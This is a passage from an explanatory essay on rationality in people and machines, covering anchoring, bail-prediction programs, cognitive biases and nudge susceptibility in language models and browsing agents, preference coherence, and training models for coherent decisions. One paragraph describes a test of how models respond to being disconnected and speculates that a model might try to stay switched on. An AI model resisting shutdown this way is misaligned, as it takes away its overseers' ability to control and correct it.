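DeMiguel and colleagues calculated from US stock market figures that the standard version of Markowitz's rule would need more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Investors typically use five or ten years of data.

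A faster computer doesn't solve this problem, because the investor lacks data. A machine with ten years of returns has as much reason as a person to use the simple rule. With a longer record, fewer assets, or larger real differences between them, it should optimise. In Chinese markets, optimisation has beaten the equal split when there were many assets, although trading costs removed nearly all the gain unless the method ruled out short selling.

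Gigerenzer is right that some shortcuts that look lazy are statistically sound, but people also split their money equally where it makes little sense. If an employer's pension plan offers four share funds and one bond fund, an equal split puts 80% into shares. If the plan offers four bond funds and one share fund, it puts 20% into shares. The employee's attitude to risk is the same in both cases, so at least one of these portfolios probably doesn't suit her. DeMiguel and colleagues recommend the equal split only as a benchmark for better methods to beat.

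### When it pays to stop thinking

Another defence of human biases is that they save effort. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) explains human thinking as the best use of limited computing power, in effect applying Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality to people. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) uses this approach to explain why people adjust their estimates too little from an initial value.

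In their model, a person adjusts her estimate away from the anchor in small steps, each of which takes time. Early steps reduce the error much more than later ones. Eventually the next step would reduce it too little to justify the time, so she stops with her estimate still too close to the anchor.

Suppose that with unlimited time she would settle on 25%, and that each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance. If she starts d points away, her error after t steps is

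d × 0.8ᵗ

Each point of error carries a penalty of 1. If a step carries a penalty of 2, another step is worthwhile only while her error is above 10 points, because each step removes a fifth of her error and a fifth of 10 is 2. If the penalty for a step is 0.5, she should continue until her error is 2.5 points or less.

| Anchor | Estimate if a step costs 2 | Estimate if a step costs 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
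| 10 | 15.4, after 2 steps | 23.0, after 9 steps |
| 65 | 33.4, after 7 steps | 27.2, after 13 steps |

The two anchors lead to estimates 18 points apart when thinking takes a lot of effort, and about 4 points apart when it takes little. In both cases, her estimates are the best she can make given the effort required.

The model predicts that people will adjust less when delays are penalized more heavily, and more when mistakes are. *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018), by the same group, reports two experiments that confirmed this, both when the experimenters supplied the anchor and when people came up with their own. As further support, Lieder and colleagues cite earlier evidence that time pressure, distraction and alcohol reduce adjustment, and that people who know a subject well can be immune to anchoring.

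This explains why people stop adjusting their estimates early, but not why they start from a number on a wheel of fortune. Lieder and colleagues reply that a number in a question is usually a clue to the answer in ordinary conversation, so starting from it is a sensible habit. That is plausible, though Tversky and Kahneman's participants had just watched the wheel spin and so had reason to think the number was random. A more general worry is that a theorist can make almost any bias look rational by assuming the right costs. Experiments that set the costs in advance protect best against this.

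If Lieder and colleagues are right, a machine that needs less time and effort to think than a person does should anchor less, but it will still anchor a little if it reaches its estimates in the same way. The framing effect is much harder to justify. Subtracting 400 from 600 takes almost no computation, so a machine has no good reason to show the effect.

### Where machines do better

Simple formulas have outperformed professionals for decades. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a review published in 2000 by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined 136 studies in which both experts and a formula predicted human health or behaviour, such as a patient's diagnosis or a student's grades. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts in 6% to 16%.

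Many of these formulas do little more than add up a few weighted scores. Their advantage comes from giving the same answer whenever the facts are the same and weighting each fact by how well it has predicted past outcomes, rather than from cleverer reasoning. People seem to be good at collecting information (a doctor may notice that a patient is hiding something) but worse at combining it.

Bail decisions are a harder test. In New York City, judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and state law requires them to consider only the risk that a defendant won't return to court. In a 2018 paper, Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues trained a program on past cases to predict this risk from the charge, the defendant's record and his age. (The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* summarizes for officials an earlier working paper version.) By their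 estimate, letting the program choose whom to release would have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without more missed court dates.

These estimates depend partly on guesses, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court if released. When the program would have released someone the judge jailed, the researchers assumed that he would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. But the judge may have jailed him for a good reason that isn't in the data, such as a threat to flee.

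To check the result, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that New York assigns cases to judges roughly at random and that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict one each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 14 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 11 do. The program then picks the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. If 6 of those 10 missed court, the program's 80 releases would have led to only 8 missed dates, against the strict judge's 11. The outcomes are all known, because the lenient judge released all 90. The program also did better than the stricter judges when this test was run on the real data. However, the test only covers jailing additional people, so it can't show what would happen if the program released someone whom even lenient judges would jail.

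A model that Kleinberg and colleagues trained only to imitate the judges also did better than the judges. This suggests that when judges departed from their usual practice, they were often responding to something irrelevant rather than to useful private information.

The economist Ashesh Rambachan analysed 758,027 New York bail decisions and estimated that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. That figure is a share of judges, not of errors, so it doesn't support the conclusion in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* that algorithms would be 20% more accurate. Rambachan stresses that replacing judges with an algorithm wouldn't necessarily be better, because that depends on what the justice system is trying to achieve.

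### How language models acquire biases

The bail program learned from what defendants did, whereas language models learn largely from what people wrote, and then from people's opinions of the models' answers. Language models therefore have many more chances to pick up human habits. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, ran 30,000 tests for 30 biases on 20 models and found each bias in at least some models.

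Some biases are stronger in models than in people. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. When a dilemma set good consequences against a moral rule, the models preferred doing nothing more strongly than people did. In a second study, most of the models, unlike the people, also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. Such a model might answer "no" both when a user asks whether she should report a colleague's fraud and when she asks whether she should keep quiet about it. Both biases appeared again in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

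The preference for doing nothing isn't clearly irrational, since many moral philosophers think causing harm is worse than allowing it. But giving opposite advice on the same dilemma when only the wording changes is incoherent, and it could matter a great deal to someone who takes the advice.

A biased answer may also be what the user asked for. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, had 1,100 people make choices while talking to a chatbot. In one scenario, participants chose between jobs at two colleges, and some were told that they already worked at one of them. People were more likely to choose an option when it was the existing arrangement, a tendency called *status quo bias*. When Pilli and Nallur told models based on GPT-4 and GPT-5 to imitate the participants, the models showed the bias too, as an accurate imitation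 required.

The choices of models that act for a user are more worrying. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a web browser much as a person does. They had 3,600 agents, built on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, shop at a simulated online grocery for a meal with friends. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories. The shop *nudged* some agents by selecting one of the two products in advance, and others by labelling one as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product the shop favoured, so agents that ignored the nudges would pick the favoured product half the time.

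| Shop | Favoured product chosen, reasoning off | Favoured product chosen, reasoning high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Product labelled as most satisfying | 96% | 98% |

Both nudges affected the agents more strongly than they had affected people in the experiment that Halimeh and colleagues copied. On average, step-by-step reasoning made agents somewhat less likely to accept the preselected product but slightly more likely to follow the label. Models differed widely, however. With reasoning, the share of trials in which Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product fell from 84% to 48%, so the nudge no longer had any visible effect.

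Preselecting a product raised the odds that agents would choose it about ninefold. The probability less than doubled, so Halimeh and colleagues are wrong to say that agents became roughly nine times as likely to choose it. Following the label may not have been a mistake either, since customer satisfaction is evidence of quality and the user hadn't expressed a preference. Keeping a preselected product is harder to justify, though it does the user little harm if the two products are about equally good. A tougher test would give the agents a clear reason to choose the other product, such as a user's request for the cheapest one.

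Developers who want to remove a bias need to know where it came from.

| Source of the bias | Evidence for this source | Likely remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human text | The model shows the bias before any fine-tuning. | Change the text, or train against the bias later |
| Fine-tuning, the further training that makes a model follow instructions | The bias appears or grows during fine-tuning. | Change the examples or the ratings |
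| Too little computation | The bias shrinks when the model can take more steps. | Allow more steps, or give the model a calculator |

It can be difficult to tell whether a language model's biases come from the text it first learned from or from its fine-tuning data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested this by measuring 32 biases in models that differed in only one respect. The researchers first fine-tuned the same model on the same data several times, changing only the random numbers used in training, and then swapped the fine-tuning data between models. Models that had learned from the same original text had more similar biases than models that shared only their fine-tuning data, so most of the pattern of biases seems to come from the original text.

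Other evidence points to fine-tuning. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without it and concluded that fine-tuning for use as a chatbot was the likely source of both moral biases. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) found three other biases to be stronger in models trained to follow instructions, but left open whether that training had created the biases or only intensified them. These findings are compatible, since fine-tuning could both bring out habits a model had already learned from human text and add new ones. The tendency to answer "no" is probably new, since people don't have it.

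The best-known example of a possible computational bias is a puzzle about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, as did GPT-3, an early language model, but the right answer is 5 cents. GPT-3 may have needed more steps to work this out, or may have copied a popular mistake. Counting the letters in an invented word is a cleaner test, because a model can't have read the answer anywhere. When Halimeh and colleagues gave their six models a short letter-counting test that included such words, accuracy rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with it. Reasoning also made the agents more responsive to the satisfaction label, so if following the label is a bias, more computation doesn't remove it.

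### One standard or two

Making machines act only rationally would hold them to a standard that people often miss. Psychologists and philosophers call a person irrational when she doesn't reason as she ought to. In *Normative and Descriptive Rationality*, Tarek Besold and Sara Uckelman say that designers want machines to reason as people actually do, and they think this is the right aim, because people need to understand the machines they work with and tend to fear what they can't predict. A perfectly rational machine would almost certainly fail the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation.

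This argument is stronger for companion machines than for lending programs. An applicant can understand that a bank refused her loan because of her debts, and the explanation would be no clearer if the bank's software also anchored on irrelevant numbers. Besold and Uckelman make an exception for pocket calculators, which only have to be correct, and many people would want that exception to cover lending programs too.

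The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed calling a person's behaviour rational if she wouldn't wish to change it after seeing an analysis of it. Someone who understands why her answers to Allais's problem violate Independence, and still prefers them, is rational in this sense. This standard is hard to apply to a lending program, because the people who can change the program are its designers. If they see that it treats identical applicants differently and leave it alone, their decision hardly settles whether the applicants have a complaint.

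Some behaviour that looks irrational is useful in machines. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi mention the random actions that learning agents take in order to explore, and strategies that give up some profit to limit a possible loss. Suppose the earlier lender, with $100 to gain from a repaid loan and $1,000 to lose on a default, estimates from a few old loans that applicants without a credit history repay 85% of the time. It would expect to lose $65 on each of them, so it refuses them all. If 95% would actually repay, it gives up $45 on every refusal and never finds out, because it only sees repayment on the loans it makes. Lending to 200 of these applicants at random would cost $13,000 by the lender's own estimate, but the results could lead it to lend to the next 10,000, for an expected profit of $450,000.

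Each of the 200 loans looks irrational on its own, but the policy makes sense if the lender counts the value of what it will learn. A rule that required every decision to maximise expected profit would forbid the policy. Courts could collect the missing bail data in the same way, by releasing some defendants at random, but few people would accept that.

Philosophers also disagree about whether we should demand better explanations for machines' decisions than for people's. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and three colleagues argue against this double standard. When a judge explains a decision, she gives reasons such as the defendant's record. Nobody expects her to describe what her neurons were doing, and psychologists have found that people are often wrong about what influenced them. Zerilli and his colleagues think it would be unfair to reject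 a program for being opaque when human decision-makers are opaque too, and that we should generally expect the same kind of explanation from programs that we accept from people.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply, in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), that some situations, such as automated transport, justify holding algorithms to a higher standard. One reason to agree is that people make familiar mistakes. If a driver says she missed a stop sign because the sun was in her eyes, other people know roughly when it might happen again. A neural network might miss the sign because of a sticker that no human driver would notice, and "it didn't recognise the sign" wouldn't help anyone predict the next failure. An engineer would need to know which image features the network was using.

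Scale is another reason to demand more of machines. A bank may run the same biased program in every branch, whereas a biased loan officer affects only the applicants she meets. Machines are also much easier to examine. A court can run a program on the same case a thousand times in an afternoon, changing only the defendant's postcode. It can't test a judge this way because she would remember the case.

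## Whether training makes language models coherent

Developers train language models to predict text, follow instructions and finish tasks, and little of this training directly rewards coherence. Some researchers think models become more coherent anyway as they become more capable. If so, a regulator who wants coherent lending decisions may only need to wait for better models, though Omohundro's worry about machines that pursue bad goals efficiently would also become more pressing. Otherwise, developers will have to train for coherence, perhaps with penalties like Andrews's.

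### Evidence that coherence emerges

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, had GPT-3.5 divide budgets in tasks about risk, time, food and sharing with others. They scored its choices with Afriat's efficiency index, which is 1 when some utility function fits all the choices. According to Andrews, the average score was above 0.997 in all four kinds of task, higher than people had scored in similar experiments. But each task involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, so the model had few chances to make inconsistent choices. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, add that the result depended heavily on how the prompts were worded.

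*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim. It made language models choose between pairs drawn from 510 short statements about the state of the world, on subjects from personal finances to global politics. According to *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), it reported that a utility function fitted the models' choices, that the choices were stable and transitive, and that larger, more capable models were more coherent.

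Models don't always give the same answer twice, so researchers need a utility function that predicts how often a model will choose each option. A common formula is

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))))

If a model chooses A over B in 73% of trials, A's utility is about 1 higher than B's. If it also chooses B over C in 73% of trials, it should choose A over C in about 88%. If it usually chooses C over A instead, no utilities fit all three results.

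Giving each of the 510 statements a single utility leaves only 510 numbers to adjust, while the statements form about 130,000 possible pairs. A good fit to the model's choices on many of those pairs would therefore be a real finding, despite the philosophical objection, which Ajayi and colleagues mention, that some utility function can always be fitted to a set of choices. But a good fit wouldn't guarantee that the model will make sensible choices about a statement that wasn't on the list.

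Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern directly.

| Axiom | What the model had to do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | Choose the same option when the order is reversed | $100 today or $105 tomorrow |
| Transitivity | Avoid circular rankings of three options | Lying to save a life, telling the truth and letting someone die, or saying nothing and letting someone die |
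| Continuity | Switch only once between a sure sum and a lottery as the lottery improves | A sure $20, or a lottery between $30 and $10 |
| Independence | Keep the same ranking when both options get the same extra risk | $30 or $20, then a 67% chance of each with $10 otherwise |

In several model families, models that reasoned step by step before answering satisfied the axioms more often than those that didn't. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality.

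This is good evidence that reasoning helps, but in the tests of Continuity and Independence the model was told to maximise its money. A model could pass them by comparing sums correctly, without having any preferences of its own. The other two tests often did not specify a goal, so they are better evidence about the model's own preferences.

Tak and colleagues also studied what a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, did when nobody gave it a goal. When choosing between a gamble and a sure sum, it nearly always picked the one with the higher expected value. But it was much less rational about ordinary goods such as mugs and umbrellas. On average it would pay up to $7.89 for an item but sell the same item for as little as $5.17. A dealer could therefore use it as a money pump, making $2.72 each time by selling it an item at the first price and buying it back at the second. People usually make the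 opposite mistake and demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

Even a coherent model's preferences may be easy to change. When Tak and colleagues told the model to act as though it were mildly afraid, it stopped gambling altogether. Steering models towards emotions only slightly lowered their scores on the axioms. A bank that relied on those scores could therefore miss that a sentence in an applicant's email had made its lending program far more cautious.

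### Preferences that break when one detail changes

Ajayi and colleagues designed a harder test of the preferences that *Utility Engineering* had reported. Suppose a model prefers an excellent electric generator to a decent one, and a decent one to a free holiday. If it chooses the holiday over the excellent generator, its preferences are circular.

The researchers took statements from the original list and had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, write three worse and three better versions of each, changing a single property. People reviewed the results, and another model, GPT-5.5, checked that each version was better than the one before. This left 100 series of seven statements. They then compared every statement with 30 others from outside its series, making each comparison 20 times and putting each option first in half of them.

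For each series and each outside statement, this gives seven numbers, p₁ to p₇, for how often the model chose each version. The model passes if the numbers never fall:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇

A model that chose the fourth version in 50% of trials and the fifth in 45% would fail, even if everything else was in order. Each model took this test 3,000 times, once for each combination of the 100 series and 30 outside statements.

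On average, the 16 configurations passed about 60% of the time. When asked to compare two versions from the same series directly, the models chose the better one about 97% of the time. So the models could usually identify the better generator, but their choices between generators and holidays often did not reflect that difference.

| Model | Tests passed, reasoning off | Tests passed, reasoning on | Clear upward trend, reasoning off | Clear upward trend, reasoning on |
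| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the pass rate of every GPT-5.4 model, but size didn't have a consistent effect. Mini did better than the full-sized GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, might make the small model more coherent. They haven't tested this, and three commercial models from one family are too few to separate the effect of size from that of their other differences.

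The test is strict because a model must keep all six neighbouring pairs in order to pass. If it kept each pair in order 92% of the time, independently, it would pass only about 61% of the time (0.92⁶). So a pass rate near 60% is compatible with fairly orderly preferences. Ajayi and colleagues checked this by predicting choices they had set aside. Given one trial in which the model chose the version from the series and one in which it didn't, their formula gave the first a higher probability about 92% of the time, compared with 66% when they shuffled the order of the versions. The models were clearly responding to the differences between versions, but not reliably enough to rule out contradictions.

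The test is also lenient in one way, because a model passes if it never chooses any of the seven versions. This can be coherent, since someone might prefer world peace to any generator, however good, but it doesn't test whether the model would rank the generators correctly. Reasoning reduced the share of clear upward trends in all six models in the table, so part of its apparent benefit may come from models choosing the same side throughout. It would be useful to know the pass rate for only the tests in which the model's choices changed.

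Some failures might also reflect gaps in the models' preferences rather than circular preferences. Someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against her wedding album might pick the egg if forced to choose, then pick the album over the egg plus a dollar. Ajayi and colleagues didn't let models decline to choose. They point out that the models usually chose the same option in nearly every trial, but this doesn't rule out gaps. They ran the models at a temperature of zero, a setting that makes a model give its most probable answer, so a very slight leaning would look like a firm preference.

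Ajayi and colleagues found more contradictions about religion and personal freedom than about protecting life and species, and suggest that the models may reproduce disagreements in their training data. This explanation is plausible, but only one of the 100 series concerned religion, three concerned personal freedom, and four concerned life and species, so the overall pass rates are much better evidence than the differences between subjects.

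### Mistakes that change from one attempt to the next

A model can also be inconsistent by answering the same question differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They divide a model's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers are spread around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over a set of questions:

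error-incoherence = total variance / total error

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and the error is the average squared distance from 10.

| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 half the time and 12 half the time | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 half the time and 14 half the time | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |

The first two models have the same average error, but the first makes one mistake consistently, whereas the second makes mistakes that cancel out on average. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues apply the same idea to the probabilities of the answers.

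One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software-repair tasks from SWE-bench, and safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. It usually ran each question at least 30 times. In every setting, error-incoherence rose with longer reasoning or more actions.

This could be because harder tasks take longer and produce more erratic mistakes. To test this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each task into longer and shorter ones, measuring length by the amount of reasoning for science questions and by the number of actions for software tasks. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, though the two groups were about equally accurate. So difficulty can't explain the whole pattern. A model may still have written more because it had become confused, in which case cutting its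 reasoning short wouldn't help.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were as inconsistent or slightly more so, though Hägele and colleagues say this trend is noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small networks of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks made smaller errors, but the consistent part of their error (bias) fell faster than the inconsistent part (variance), so a larger share of the remaining error was inconsistent.

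A rise in error-incoherence isn't necessarily bad. Suppose a model's code passes a particular software test in a fraction p of attempts, and score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Then

error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

so the error-incoherence for that test is p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p. A model that always fails the test scores 0, and one that passes in 90% of attempts scores 0.9. Most users would much prefer the second model. On the hardest questions, a model that improves from never being right to sometimes being right may therefore look more incoherent just because it has improved.

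Error-incoherence also describes a model's results rather than its aims, so a model could score as incoherent while pursuing one goal by different means. Hägele and colleagues found that Sonnet 4 answered a question about disconnection differently in nearly every attempt. This suggests that it had no settled response, but it could in principle have been trying different ways to stay switched on.

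### Why reasoning can help and still go with erratic mistakes

Tak and colleagues found that reasoning made models more coherent, and Hägele and colleagues found that longer reasoning went with more incoherent errors. These findings are compatible because the axioms require a model's answers to different questions to fit together, while error-incoherence compares its answers to the same question and counts only the part of them that is wrong. A model that always gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance has no variance, but anyone could make a Dutch book against it.

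The comparisons also differ. Tak and colleagues, like Ajayi and colleagues, compared models that reasoned with models that didn't. Hägele and colleagues' main result covers only models that reasoned, and compares cases where they happened to reason briefly with cases where they happened to reason at length. Giving models a larger reasoning budget is a different test, and when the researchers did this, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

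Averaging several answers reduces inconsistency more reliably. Averaging E independent answers leaves the bias unchanged and divides the variance by E. A model with a bias² of 4 and a variance of 4 has an error-incoherence of 0.5. Averaging four of its answers reduces the variance to 1 and the error-incoherence to 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that variance fell in this way when they averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to science questions. This would work for a lending program that estimates an applicant's chance of repaying, because it can make several estimates before deciding. It works much less well for an agent that takes actions it can't undo, such as permanently deleting files.

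All the models in these experiments are older than the strongest ones available in October 2026, which may do better, but more recent work still gives reasons for doubt. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for the probabilities of events based on stock returns, then used de Finetti's test to calculate how much a bettor could be certain of winning against those probabilities. They found substantial incoherence, which grew when the events had richer logical connections. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make it ten times worse. This would be a serious weakness in a lending program, because loan applications contain many irrelevant details.

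*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) separates three ways in which a model's probabilities can permit a Dutch book. The model may give one event different probabilities under different descriptions, such as "she repays" and "she does not default". It may give a narrower event, such as repaying early, a higher probability than a broader one that includes it, such as repaying at all. Or its probabilities for a complete list of alternatives may not add up to 1. These distinctions could help developers choose a remedy, since a model whose probabilities change with the description needs different training from one whose probabilities don't add up to 1.

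### Training models to act on their beliefs

Developers can train models to be coherent rather than wait for coherence to emerge. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) taught small models to combine a probability with the penalties for two possible mistakes. In one of their cases, a 27-year-old student has passed none of her courses, and the model must decide whether to offer her academic support. The penalty is 100 for supporting her if she would have stayed anyway, and 1,000 for not supporting her if she drops out.

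Let p be the chance that she drops out. Call the cost of acting unnecessarily c_FP, for a false positive, and the cost of wrongly doing nothing c_FN, for a false negative. The expected cost of offering support is (1 − p) × c_FP, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × c_FN. These are equal when

p = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN) = 100 / (100 + 1,000) ≈ 0.091

So the model should offer support if it estimates her chance of dropping out at more than about 9%. At an estimate of 20%, offering support has an expected cost of 80, compared with 200 for doing nothing.

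Yamin and colleagues prepared 200 cases from 20 datasets on subjects including medicine, finance and equipment failure. They first asked each model for a probability without mentioning costs. Then, in a new conversation, they gave it the same evidence along with the costs and asked for both a probability and a decision. They used five pairs of costs and described each decision in eight ways, for example as a bet, an insurance purchase or a choice whether to intervene.

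This design reveals two kinds of mistake. A model might change its estimate of the chance that the student will drop out when only the cost of support has changed. Or it might report a 20% chance and then do nothing, although that estimate implies that it should act.

The six models, from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, made both mistakes often. When they answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just reported, and the larger models did only slightly better. When Yamin and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, three of the models contradicted themselves in only 5% to 8% of decisions. Mentioning the costs also moved the models' probabilities by considerably more than random variation would explain.

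The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its own original probabilities, paired with the decisions that followed from them. The training data didn't show which students had actually dropped out, so the researchers were teaching coherence rather than accuracy. They trained some versions to answer directly and others to write out the calculation.

Both kinds of training helped. Among the versions that wrote out the calculation, the three that had already reasoned well made inconsistent decisions less than 2% of the time on familiar kinds of description. What the directly trained versions learned about decisions carried over well to new subjects, where five of the six had error rates within three percentage points of their rates in familiar ones.

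Training carried over less well to new ways of presenting the costs. When the researchers left a class of descriptions, such as bets and trades, out of training, the directly trained models still made inconsistent decisions 16% to 43% of the time on that class. Three of the models trained to write out the calculation did worse on such descriptions than they had before training, when simply asked to reason. They seem to have learned to handle particular kinds of problem better than they learned the general rule. This matters because a user asking for advice about a loan is unlikely to present the costs in one of eight standard formats.

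Yamin and colleagues also tested whether models would identify missing information. In the student's case, they left out the cost of unnecessary support and added the irrelevant fact that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. A coherent model should answer that the decision can't be made, because without that cost there is no threshold. When answering directly, untrained models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training, the smallest Gemma model did so in 85% of cases and the others in at least 93%.

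But the same training made models worse at making decisions when nothing was missing. The best arrangement used two models, one to check that the problem was complete and another to decide. For five of the six pairs, this gave the right result in 88% to 99% of cases. A bank could copy this design fairly easily by having one program return incomplete applications and another decide the rest.

These were small models making simple decisions, and Yamin and colleagues note that earlier evaluations found the most capable models to be fairly but not perfectly coherent in their decisions. Training of this kind also preserves any mistaken beliefs a model starts with. A model that wrongly assigns every student a 5% chance of dropping out would learn to refuse support to all of them.

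### Teaching better beliefs and repairing answers

Other researchers have tried to improve the beliefs themselves. Andrews reports that Qiu and colleagues (2026) found language models poor at applying Bayes' rule, and greatly improved them by training them on a Bayesian model's predictions. Suppose half of all travellers care mainly about price and choose the cheapest flight 90% of the time, while the rest choose it 30% of the time. After seeing one traveller choose the cheapest flight twice, a Bayesian gives a 90% chance that she cares mainly about price, and so an 84% chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3) that she will choose the cheapest flight again. A language model trained on such predictions would learn from the 84% even if she then bought a more expensive ticket, so its training would include how much the evidence should shift its predictions. According to Andrews, the improvement carried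 over to new tasks. However, the method needs a Bayesian model to learn from, and nobody can write one down for most of the questions people ask.

Training for accuracy can also improve coherence. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a model for forecasting events correctly and found that its forecasts also became more consistent, although the training didn't reward consistency. This makes sense because incoherent probabilities can't all be right. The result is probably the best evidence that ordinary training can produce coherence as a side effect, at least where developers can check the answers.

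A program can also correct a model's answers without changing the model. In *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (2025), Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper showed that someone could exploit language models' inconsistent probabilities with Dutch books and their circular preferences with money pumps. Andrews says they repaired such inconsistencies by processing the models' answers afterwards. For example, a program could replace a model's probabilities with the nearest coherent ones, though these might be just as inaccurate. The program must also know which answers belong together, which is easy for the probabilities of rain and no rain but much harder for answers about 100,000 loan files.

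### From single choices to long tasks

Most of these experiments test models on single questions, while companies increasingly want agents that work for hours and decide for themselves what to do next. Even a low rate of inconsistency could matter in such work. If each of an agent's 50 decisions independently has a 2% chance of being inconsistent, the agent will get through all 50 without an inconsistency only about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). It may be able to correct some of these mistakes but not others, such as sending a payment to the wrong person.

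Yamin and colleagues told models the two possible actions and how bad each mistake would be. An agent on an open-ended task has to work these things out itself. If someone running a small business asks it to "improve our cash flow", it has to think of possible actions, estimate their effects, and judge how much its employer minds upsetting customers who pay late. It might be coherent at each of these steps and still misunderstand what the employer wants.

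The software tasks that Hägele and colleagues used are the closest of these experiments to such work, since an agent takes many actions and each affects what it can do next. The researchers expect failures on long tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal, because random errors tend to build up unless something corrects them. This is a reasonable reading of their results, but small consistent errors also build up and can eventually matter more than random ones.

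Suppose an agent buys supplies for a company. Its spending on each purchase is off by a random amount with a variance of 1 (in squared dollars), and it also overspends by an average of 10 cents per purchase. After n purchases, the variance of its total spending is n and the squared bias is (0.1n)².

| Purchases | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.91 |
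| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.09 |

After ten purchases the agent's errors look almost entirely random, but after a thousand they come mostly from its tendency to overspend. An evaluation of only the first ten purchases would have missed the overspending, which is the costlier problem.

Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with known right answers, where they think the training goals were close to what developers intended. They warn that consistent errors could dominate if developers train a capable model towards a badly chosen goal.

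## Whether rational behaviour can be specified and checked in a learning system

To avoid training a model towards a badly chosen goal, a developer has to state a better one in a form that training can use. In *reinforcement learning*, that form is a reward, a number the system receives after each action, and training adjusts the system to increase its total reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued that people can describe everything they mean by goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of such a reward. If this *reward hypothesis* is true, designers can specify any goal by choosing the right numbers.

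### What a reward can express

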